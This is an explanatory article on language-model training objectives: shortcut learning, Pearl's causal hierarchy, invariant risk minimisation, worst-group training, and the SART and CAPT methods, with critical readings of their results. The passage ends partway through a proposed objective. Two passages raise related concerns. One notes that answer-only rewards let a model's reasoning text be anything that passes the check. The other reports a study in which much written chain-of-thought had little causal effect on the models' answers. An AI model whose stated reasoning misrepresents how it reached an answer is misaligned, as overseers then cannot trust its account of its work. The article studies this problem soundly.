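# Training objectives for AI reasoning: surface shortcuts, causal structure and self-correction

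## Shortcuts, causal structure and self-correction: what the terms mean

A training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers as a computer model learns, such as prediction error or a reward for correct answers. In language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the objective affects how a model reaches its answers as well as how often they are right. A model can get an answer right by using the facts that determine it, or by using features that merely appeared alongside right answers in its training data, and many objectives score both the same. Researchers have proposed objectives that favour the first approach, and others that train a model to judge and correct its own work. The terms used to assess these objectives come partly from machine learning and partly from the mathematical theory of cause and effect.

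### How developers train a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts.

Training starts with next-token prediction. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the parameters so that, at each position, the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective as a sum over all positions t in the text:

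J = Σ log P(x_t | x_0, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given". The logarithm is zero for a probability of 1 and drops steeply as the probability shrinks. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11 at that position, and one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6. Any regularity in the text that improves the predictions raises the total, whatever causes the regularity.

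The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate chosen outputs, which for reasoning are worked solutions. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes the data as triples of a question, a rationale and an answer. Training raises the probability of the rationale and answer given the question. The trained model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes its final answer. The objective is still prediction, but on a smaller and more selectively chosen set of text.

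Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by trial and error instead of imitation. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, and a verifier, typically a simple program, checks each answer against the known one. Only correct answers earn a reward, and an update rule then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*. The objective is the average reward over questions and attempts. If a correct answer earns 1, the objective for a single question is the model's chance of getting it right, so a model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten has an expected reward of 0.3.

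Real pipelines have more steps than this. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the reasoning version of the open model Olmo 3 went through three rounds of training on text, followed by SFT on reasoning, training on preferences between outputs, and then RLVR. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called RLVR the major new stage of 2025 and wrote that it leads models to develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans". The caution in "look like" is warranted because, in RLVR's basic form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the text before it can be anything that raises the chance of passing.

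### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups a range of odd failures in trained models under the name "shortcut learning". Its first example is a small neural network (language models are vastly larger ones) trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned where each shape appeared and nothing about what it looked like.

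At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Testing on more pictures of the same sort cannot distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training data indicates which one the network's makers intended.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution (the kind of data the model trained on) but fails when incidental features change and the intended rule still holds. It relies on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the right answer in the data without determining it, such as location in the toy case. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on. A shift exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation. For example, the location rule would probably still work if all the pictures were slightly dimmer. Overfitting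 is a different fault, in which a rule fails even on new data of the same kind as the training data.

The same thing happens outside toy cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. BERT, an early language model from Google, beat chance at picking the right line of argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". Once experimenters removed such cues, its performance dropped to chance.

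Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so they are poor evidence about what a 2026 model does. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the systems being weak. Grazing cows stand on grass most of the time, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show grass too. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the quantities and relations in a problem determine the answer whatever anyone intended.

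### Causal models and three kinds of question

These definitions lean heavily on the word "determine", and the theory of causal models gives it an exact sense. A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each arises from its direct causes and chance. In the notation of Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, each rule has the form

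v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

where pa_i stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of variable v_i, and u_i for influences from outside the model, to which a probability distribution applies. The arrow runs one way. Rain makes people open umbrellas, and closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain, even though open umbrellas are excellent evidence of it.

Observations alone often can't determine which way the causal arrows point. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) use the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something else, such as economic development, might drive both. All three models can produce the same observations, but they make different predictions about what would happen if somebody changed the number of storks. Setting a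 variable from outside like this is called an intervention, written do(X). In the model, it means replacing the rule for X with a constant and leaving every other rule unchanged.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of this theory. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

| Level | Question | Notation |
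|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell us about Y? | P(Y given X) |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if we set X? | P(Y given do(X)) |
| Counterfactual | Given what actually happened, what would Y have been under a different X? | P(Y under X = x, given the actual X and Y) |

Answers at one level do not in general yield answers at the level above.

### A common cause, in numbers

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented medical example to show how much the levels can differ. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistance usually causes hypertension, and doctors usually prescribe a certain drug to patients with hypertension. Resistance is therefore a common cause of taking the drug and of surviving, since it makes both more likely. The example's probabilities give the following numbers for 1,000 patients.

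| | Patients | Take the drug | Go without | Survival with drug | Survival without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 250 | 215 | 35 | 100% | 70% |
| Not resistant | 750 | 75 | 675 | 0% | 30% |

The hospital records would show that 215 of the 290 patients who take the drug survive, so P(survival given drug) = 215/290 = 0.74. The survival rate among the 710 who don't take it is 0.32, so the drug appears very effective.

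If a health official gave the drug to everyone, the 250 resistant patients would live and the other 750 would die, so P(survival given do(drug)) = 0.25. If the official withheld it from everyone, 175 resistant patients and 225 others would live, a rate of 0.40. Giving everyone the drug would therefore cause 150 more deaths per thousand than withholding it, even though the drug is associated with high survival.

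The arithmetic behind the reversal is simple. When a third variable Z affects both X and Y, and is the only thing that does, Pearl gives the effect of an intervention as

P(Y given do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y given X, z) × P(z)

With Z as resistance, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25. The observed figure differs only because it weights the same two survival rates by the mix of patients who happened to take the drug. Of those patients, 74% were resistant, which gives 1 × 0.74 + 0 × 0.26 = 0.74. Using the formula requires data on Z and the assumption that no other common cause exists. In this simple set-up, the data can neither confirm nor refute that assumption.

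The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died, 483 per thousand on average. It would have saved only the resistant ones, about 2%. No trial could measure this directly, because nobody can go back and give the same patients the drug.

In this example the drug does have an effect, which is harmful on balance. But two quantities can also be perfectly associated when one has no effect on the other. Suppose someone rolls two dice and records their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, the difference is certainly zero. If they instead write down "2" as the sum regardless of the roll, the difference is still zero only one time in six.

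Interventions matter for shortcuts because they change the distribution of the data. A program that predicted survival from drug use would work well until doctors changed their prescribing habits, and then it would fail in much the way the pneumonia classifier failed at new hospitals. Causal rules tend to hold up better under such changes. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so a model that learned this rule in one country could work in the other. Someone, or some training procedure, has to find the right variables first, though, and Schölkopf and colleagues treat finding them in raw data as a central unsolved problem.

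Pearl concluded in 2018 that a system that optimises some property of observed data, without reference to anything beyond the data, stays at the level of association whatever its objective. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues supports part of this claim by showing that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. But text contains reports of experiments and many direct statements about what causes what, so a model can learn correct answers to questions about interventions without intervening in anything.

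### Three things that "learning causal structure" can mean

That possibility already separates two claims that people often run together, and there is a further one besides.

A model has causal knowledge if it correctly answers questions about cause and effect in the world, such as whether the drug above saves lives.

A model may use the features that determine the answer to a task and ignore those that merely accompany that answer. Here the system under study is the model itself, and the test is to change its input, for example by moving the star without altering its shape, and see whether the output changes.

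A model's written reasoning may also cause its answer. To test this, researchers can intervene on the chain of thought by altering or deleting a step, then check whether the final answer changes.

Each of these can be present without the others. A pocket calculator relies on exactly the features that determine a sum, but it has no causal knowledge or written reasoning. A language model might explain flawlessly why correlation is not causation, because its training text is full of such explanations, and still sort X-rays by the metal token. It might also write "the problem contains the word 'left', so subtract" and then subtract. In that case, the written reasoning did cause the answer, but the reasoning was a shortcut.

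A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions. The study leaves open whether the models used the right features in a way the text does not show. Researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed also accepted that negative findings on smaller open models may not apply to the newest commercial ones. Later sections specify which of the three claims is being discussed, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

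### One problem, two routes

A school problem reads, "A baker had 48 rolls and sold 19. How many are left?" One model works from the quantities, subtracting 19 from 48 because selling removes rolls, and gets 29. Another model also gets 29, but it uses a cruder rule of subtracting the smaller number from the larger whenever the word "left" appears.

If "left" always goes with subtraction in the source of the problems, scoring the answers won't distinguish these models, however many problems from that source are used. RLVR therefore rewards them equally. Reading their work may not help either, because both can write "48 − 19 = 29" without showing what led them to subtract, which is where they differ.

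A reworded problem might read, "A baker left home with 48 rolls and bought 19 more. How many does the baker have?" The model that works from the quantities answers 67, and the one with the cruder rule answers 29 again. Proper tests need more care than a single reworded problem, but they also change the features that usually accompany an answer separately from the facts that determine it.

### Judging and correcting one's own answers

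Self-assessment is a model's judgement of whether its answer, or a step on the way to it, is correct. In intrinsic self-correction, the model also repairs its answer, with no outside information about whether it was wrong. In correction with outside feedback, the model receives this information, such as a failed software test, a verifier's verdict or a remark from the user.

An experimenter can accidentally give a model outside feedback. If the experimenter asks the model to check its work after every answer, any correction it makes is intrinsic. If the experimenter asks only after wrong answers, the request itself reveals that the answer is wrong, and a model that always changed its answer when asked would never spoil a correct one. The distinction depends on what help the model has when it answers, so a model trained with a verifier throughout can still correct itself intrinsically, provided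 it has no verifier to consult after training.

Assessment and correction are also distinct. A model may flag a wrong answer but fail to produce a better one, or it may revise answers without judging them soundly and turn right ones into wrong ones. Reflection is the reasoning text that a model writes after its first candidate answer. It may contain a real check or only the phrases that usually accompany one.

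Self-correction does not automatically fix shortcuts, either. A model that mistakenly writes 48 − 19 = 31 may well catch the error by redoing the subtraction. But a model that subtracts whenever it sees the word "left" will wrongly answer 29 to the reworded baker problem, and if it checks that answer by the same rule, it will get 29 again and miss the error.

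## Average error, and objectives that demand stability across settings

Next-token prediction and supervised fine-tuning both minimise average error. With θ for the model's parameters and ℓ for its error on one example, training looks for

min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

where x_i is one of N inputs and y_i is its right answer. The technical name for ordinary training of this kind is empirical risk minimisation. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers working mostly with image classifiers studied how it leads to shortcuts. They also proposed objectives with an extra demand, that a rule should work in different settings or for different groups of examples. More recent work carries these ideas over to language models.

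### A shortcut that beats the intended rule

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a test called Colored MNIST, in which colour is a shortcut that predicts the training labels more accurately than the digit's shape does. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and the task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that read every digit perfectly would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set.

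| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Across the two training sets combined, colour alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Adding shape doesn't improve on that, because colour is still the better guess whenever the two disagree. The network's 87.4% is slightly higher, presumably because it memorised some individual images. Ordinary training therefore led the network to rely on colour because that minimises average error. The flipped labels are essential to the design because without them shape would predict the label perfectly, and minimising average error would lead the network to use shape instead.

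In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this kind of problem a structural failure. One example is a skin-lesion diagnosis network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph didn't show, so a rule that ignored the ink would have made more errors on the training data.

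### Ties, and the pull of simple rules

In other cases several rules do equally well on the training distribution, and training arrives at one of them more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If a structural failure were the whole explanation, the copies should have done about equally badly on the pixelated versions.

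When several features predict the label equally well, though, chance does not always decide which one a network learns. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found that training can favour simple features to an extreme degree. They counted a feature as simpler if it could separate the two classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. In one experiment, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Several standard networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Randomising the vehicles did not change their answers, but randomising the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time when trained on them alone.

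Another experiment used artificial data in which a simple feature predicted the answer 95% of the time and more complex features predicted it perfectly. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 95% of test cases right. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%. Training had led to the shortcut even though it gave a higher average error. A better objective may therefore not be enough, because the procedure that searches for a good rule also favors some rules over others.

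### Invariant risk minimisation

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label more reliably in one training set than in the other, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. Pooling the sets hides this difference. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping them as separate "environments" and penalising rules that depend on a correlation whose strength varies between them.

One of their examples connects this idea to causation. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y:

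X₁ ← noise with variance σ²

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In the first environment, the most accurate formula for predicting Y gives X₁ a weight of 1/11 and X₂ a weight of 10/11. Its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a prediction from X₁ alone, so minimising average error strongly favours relying on X₂. But in the second environment the best weights are 1/21 and 20/21, whereas the best prediction from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments. That stability matters if someone intervenes and sets X₂ to a million. Y doesn't change, and the prediction from X₁ is as accurate as before, but the formula fitted in the first environment now predicts about 909,000.

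Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Let R^e be the average error in environment e, Φ the part of the model that turns an input into features, and w the classifier that turns features into an answer. The objective is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises R^e(w ∘ Φ) in every training environment e

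Enforcing that condition exactly means solving an inner optimisation problem for each environment, so the experiments used an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w · Φ)‖² ], with w fixed at 1

Φ is now the whole model, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. The gradient ∇_w is the rate at which the error in an environment changes as w changes, so it is zero when no small rescaling of the output would help. A rule based on shape can get a zero in both environments, but a rule based on colour cannot, because it should be more confident where colour is 90% reliable than where it is 80% reliable. At each training step, the program computes the error and the penalty separately for each environment, adds them up, and adjusts the parameters to lower the total. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

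IRM requires a label showing which environment each example came from, and the environments must differ in how strongly the spurious feature predicts the answer, but nobody has to identify that feature. The greyscale model scored 73.0% on the Colored MNIST test and IRM scored 66.9%, but building the greyscale model required already knowing that colour was the problem. IRM's result is therefore more impressive than it looks beside the greyscale model's.

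### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training requires more information. Developers assign every training example to a group, typically a combination of its right answer and its spurious feature. Training then minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (average error in group g)

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made this practical for large networks. Their program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the model does badly on an example from that group. It rescales the weights so they sum to 1, then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to the weight of the example's group. The trained model doesn't need group labels for its inputs.

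The choice of groups can change which rule has the higher worst-group accuracy. If the groups are the two Colored MNIST training sets, the colour rule still does better, because its worst score is 80% and shape scores 75% in both. Grouping by colour and label together favours shape, which still scores 75% in every group, while the colour rule scores 0% in the groups where colour and label disagree.

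Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Waterbirds contains bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, the model identifies celebrities' hair colour, which correlates with gender. In MultiNLI, the model judges how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" correlate with contradiction. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst group, and includes a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often.

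| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training. The gains on the worst group also depended on more than the formula. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary and worst-group training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. A large network can fit nearly every training example, so training error is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Worst-group training did much better than ordinary training only when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by heavily penalising large parameters or by stopping training early.

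### Editing the data

Counterfactual data augmentation keeps the average-error formula and changes the data. Each training example x_i gets an edited copy x_i′ with its own right answer y_i′, and training minimises the error on both:

min over θ of Σ [ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) + ℓ(θ; x_i′, y_i′) ]

Some edits change an incidental feature and keep the answer, such as ending the problem about the baker's rolls with "How many remain?" instead of "How many are left?". Others change a fact that determines the answer and keep the rest of the wording, such as having the baker buy the 19 rolls instead of selling them.

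On Colored MNIST, the method would add a copy of each image in the opposite colour with the same label. Colour would then agree with the label exactly half the time, and a rule based on shape would have the lowest average error. In causal terms, the edit is an intervention on colour. But whoever makes the edits must know which features are incidental and be able to change them without changing anything else. That is easy for the colour of a digit and much harder for the style of a legal argument. The edits also do not remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

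### How the early claims fared

IRM attracted a lot of attention and then a lot of criticism. Its theory had gaps from the beginning. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that rules found in the training environments would carry over to new ones only for linear models, and their proof requires more environments for larger models. They had no equivalent proof for neural networks, though two environments were enough in Colored MNIST.

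Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), showed that in the nonlinear case a classifier that uses unstable features can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective. A model could therefore score well on the objective and still fail on new data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that IRMv1, the approximation to IRM, can miss the stable rule and generalise worse than ordinary training, even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples.

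Practical results were mixed too. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied IRM to a different set of coloured digits, where it did no better than ordinary training, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. The original Colored MNIST result also depended on careful settings. According to *Fishr* (2021), Arjovsky and colleagues chose their settings by a random search over 50 trials, ending with a penalty weight λ of about 91,257. A programmer's attempt to reproduce the experiment, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, got close to the published accuracy after many adjustments, but training was unstable across random seeds. When the penalty was too heavy, the model gave the same output for every image, which made it perfectly stable across environments but useless, with accuracy stuck at 50%.

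Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, then built DomainBed (2020), a shared benchmark for methods meant to generalise to new environments. *Understanding Domain Generalization* recounts that none of the methods clearly beat ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had properly tuned ordinary training too, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from comparing tuned new methods with poorly tuned ordinary training.

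Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) offered a reason why ordinary training did so well. They found that networks had often learned the intended feature along with the spurious one, and that errors came mainly from how the last layer weighted them. Retraining only that layer, on data in which the spurious correlation did not hold, was enough to fix the problem. This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that a network's output can ignore a feature, since earlier layers may still represent it. If so, a model that fails under a distribution shift may already contain most of what it needs to succeed, although someone still has to supply data that break the correlation.

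These disputes concerned networks far smaller than current language models, and they don't show how often a large model depends on shortcuts. But every remedy here required information beyond inputs and right answers, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) cites a 2022 proof that reliable generalisation to shifted data is impossible without extra information, because the training data alone cannot separate spurious features from causal ones. Readers assessing a newer method can therefore ask where its extra information comes from.

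### SART: weighting examples by their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, propose Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training (SART). It tries to detect training examples that encourage shortcuts and to reduce their influence. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction in which training on that example would move the parameters. SART compares it with the average gradient on a separate validation set, using two measurements:

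A(s) = cos(g_s, g_V)

R(s) = (gradient size from answer tokens) / (gradient size from answer and reasoning tokens)

Here g_s is the gradient of example s and g_V is that of the validation set. A(s) is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A high R(s) means that the example mostly teaches the model what to answer, with little about the steps before it. SART combines the measurements into a score, and the score into a weight:

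S(s) = α · max(0, τ_A − A(s)) + β · max(0, R(s) − τ_R)

w(s) = exp(−λ · S(s))

The experiments used α = β = 1, thresholds τ_A = 0.3 and τ_R = 0.5, and λ = 3. An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 would score 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and count for 17% of its normal weight.

SART also alters the gradients. When R(s) is above its threshold, it halves the part that comes from answer tokens. When A(s) is below 0.3, it removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This removal makes sense if the two gradients point in opposing directions. But if A(s) is between 0 and 0.3, their directions are weakly similar, and the formula removes the part they have in common. Cao and colleagues describe this step as removing what does not transfer, but that description does not fit this case.

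They tested SART on three artificial tasks, using a model with 3.2 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small modern language model. In the arithmetic task, the true rule is whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is whether a alone is at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. The table shows averages over the three tasks for some of the twelve methods they compared. "Robustness" is accuracy on test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

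| Method | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 34.4% |
| Worst-group training | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples the model finds too easy | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Removing examples estimated to be harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

A good deal of SART's very large lead comes from its validation set, whose 500 examples all follow the true rule and so give it a steady signal about which rule the researchers want. The baselines don't include the obvious comparisons, which are training directly on those 500 examples or retraining only the last layer on them. The tasks also differ from the problem that motivates the method. Cao and colleagues argue that shortcut examples are hard to find because their labels are usually correct. But if 70% of the labels follow the shortcut, most training cases like a = 7, b = 1 have the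 wrong label by the true rule, so finding them is closer to finding mislabelled data.

The reported numbers are not entirely consistent either. In the paper's comparison of settings, those used for the headline result reach only 87.6% accuracy and 74.2% robustness, though that would still beat every baseline.

There is little evidence that SART does more than improve accuracy on the chosen shift. The robustness test breaks the same shortcut that the validation set was built to exclude. A separate "reasoning" score also rises, from 55.9% to 85.5%, but on the arithmetic task it is identical to accuracy for every method with a reported breakdown, so it adds no information there. A more informative experiment would introduce a second shortcut that the validation set does not exclude.

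### Causality-Aware Post-Training: replacing names with letters

Gui and Ji's method, Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT), draws its extra information from an assumption about the task, namely that the names of the things in a logic problem don't affect its answer. They describe a problem's text X as the product of its event names E and its logical structure S, with only S determining the answer Y:

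E → X ← S → Y

If the names carry no information about the structure, the right prediction depends on the structure alone:

P(Y given X) = Σ_s P(Y given s) × P(s given X)

To approximate this, CAPT has another language model, GPT-4o-mini, find the events in a problem and replace them with placeholders. A program then swaps the placeholders for random capital letters. A question about whether a husband setting an alarm makes it more likely to ring might become one about whether K makes Q more likely. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten problems and solutions, and they rewrite test problems the same way. When Gui and Ji assigned letters alphabetically rather than at random, final accuracy was markedly worse, which they attribute to the model learning new spurious patterns from the letters.

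They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on two sets of yes-or-no problems. PrOntoQA asks for chains of deduction, such as whether a tabby is furry given a list of facts about cats and mammals. CLadder asks questions from all three of Pearl's levels. Each has a test set with familiar events, another with the events swapped so that they clash with common sense, and a third with nonsense words. These are the results for training on worked solutions:

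| Problems and training data | Method | Familiar | Swapped | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, 100 examples | Ordinary | 99.5% | 70.8% | 79.0% |
| | CAPT | 87.5% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| PrOntoQA, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 100% | 74.0% | 83.8% |
| | CAPT | 99.5% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| CLadder, 100 examples | Ordinary | 68.0% | 68.9% | 62.7% |
| | CAPT | 76.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| CLadder, 90% of the data | Ordinary | 95.4% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
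| | CAPT | 93.1% | 94.6% | 88.6% |

On PrOntoQA, extra data barely improve ordinary fine-tuning on the swapped problems, while CAPT improves to 93%. This is good evidence that names misled the ordinary model. On CLadder, CAPT has a real advantage with 100 examples, but it almost disappears with the full data. The ordinary model also does just as well on swapped events as on familiar ones, so names were probably not the main difficulty. Gui and Ji say that the drop in performance on familiar problems is consistently within 3%, but it is 12 points with 100 PrOntoQA examples.

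The experiment shows that the two models together are less sensitive to names, in the way that a greyscale camera would make any digit classifier insensitive to colour. Because GPT-4o-mini removes the names before each test, the experiment does not show whether the fine-tuned model has learned to ignore them. A direct test would give the CAPT-trained model the original wording and check whether swapping the names changed its answers. Training on letters does seem to have improved the model's deductions, since with the full data CAPT still leads by 13 points on PrOntoQA's nonsense problems, which contain no meaningful names for either method.

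Other researchers have since moved the renaming of objects into the reward check used in reinforcement learning. In either place, renaming suits only problems that state everything needed for the answer. A model cannot work out a patient's likely illness from the symptoms if "fever" has been replaced with K. Gui and Ji acknowledge that CAPT may suppress useful context.

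## Learning cause and effect from text and from generated problems

A language model reads about the world without changing anything in it. Some researchers conclude from this that no amount of text prediction can teach a model what happens under an intervention. Others have tried to supply what may be missing by generating problems from structural causal models, which let a program compute the exact answers.

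### The argument that prediction is not enough

The argument has four steps:

1. Next-token training rewards a model only for matching the patterns in its training text.
2. That text is observational data, because the model sees what occurs and never sets a variable itself.
3. Observational data almost never settle every question about interventions.
4. So a model trained this way has no reliable route to the effects of interventions.

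Step 3 is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but predicts a different result for at least one intervention. "Almost every" means that a causal model drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

The hospital example shows how this happens if the records list only who took the drug and who survived. A causal model in which the drug raises survival from 32% to 74% fits those records perfectly. It predicts 74% survival if everyone takes the drug, but the true figure is 25%. The theorem applies when we assume nothing about which way the arrows point. If we know some of the arrows, we can often calculate an effect from observations alone, as we did with the adjustment formula once the records included resistance.

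Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of the argument in *Causal Parrots*. They conjectured that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts that people had already put into its training text, having learned correlations among statements of those facts.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Chang (2026) describes that work as a formal proof, though the work's central claim is a conjecture. Chang adds the proposition that a model trained by next-token prediction on observational text cannot reliably compute P(Y given do(X)) for causal structures that the text does not explicitly represent. Chang calls the resulting error "rung collapse", which means answering a question from one of Pearl's levels with reasoning from a lower one.

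Step 2 is the weak point. The theorem's variables are things like drugs and survival, but a language model's data are words, including reports of experiments. Chang's proof ignores this difference by treating the probabilities of words as if they were P(Y given X). The proposition exempts structures that the text represents, so this objection doesn't refute it, but the exemption makes it a much weaker claim, since a person who had never read about a drug, seen it used or tested it couldn't say what it does either.

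The remaining dispute is whether models have learned general rules for reasoning about causes or only recite. If they only recite, they should fail on causal structures that are new to them. General rules should let them cope when a problem describes a new structure, or when they can run an experiment.

### Two results on what passive learners can do

In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to imitate records of an expert who first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the findings to reach a goal. The agents took no actions during training. When they could act at test time, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. Language models did something similar when the prompt included a few examples of experimentation with explanations.

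This result is compatible with the hierarchy theorem, because the expert's records contained interventions and the agents' own experiments at test time supplied the facts that passive data could not. But it refutes a broader claim that people sometimes draw from the theorem, that passive training can't produce an agent that discovers causes for itself.

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it performs well under distribution shifts. They measured performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If an agent's regret is at most δ under every shift in a large set, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The approximation becomes exact as δ falls to zero. The proof works by gradually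 mixing one shift with another and finding where the agent's preferred decision switches, since the underlying probabilities can be inferred from these switching points.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The shifts are interventions on the environment's variables, or mixtures of them, and the agent knows which shift has occurred.
- The agent's decision affects its utility directly and does not change the other variables that matter to it.
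- No single policy is best under every shift.
- The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions of probability zero.

This theorem implies that a sufficiently adaptable language model would have to contain a causal model, whatever its training objective. But nobody has shown that a language model meets the regret bound across such a large set of shifts. The theorem also implies that if the training data don't determine the causal model, those data alone can't guarantee that an agent will adapt to every shift. The agent would need more information, for example from experiments, reports of experiments or correct assumptions.

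### Chang's epistemic regret

Chang proposes to get that information from the agent's own actions. An agent that sets a variable directly, by moving an object or running a program, performs an intervention, provided the variable's usual causes do not influence what it does. The proposed objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss on the task:

L = L_task + λ · R_ep + μ · L_con

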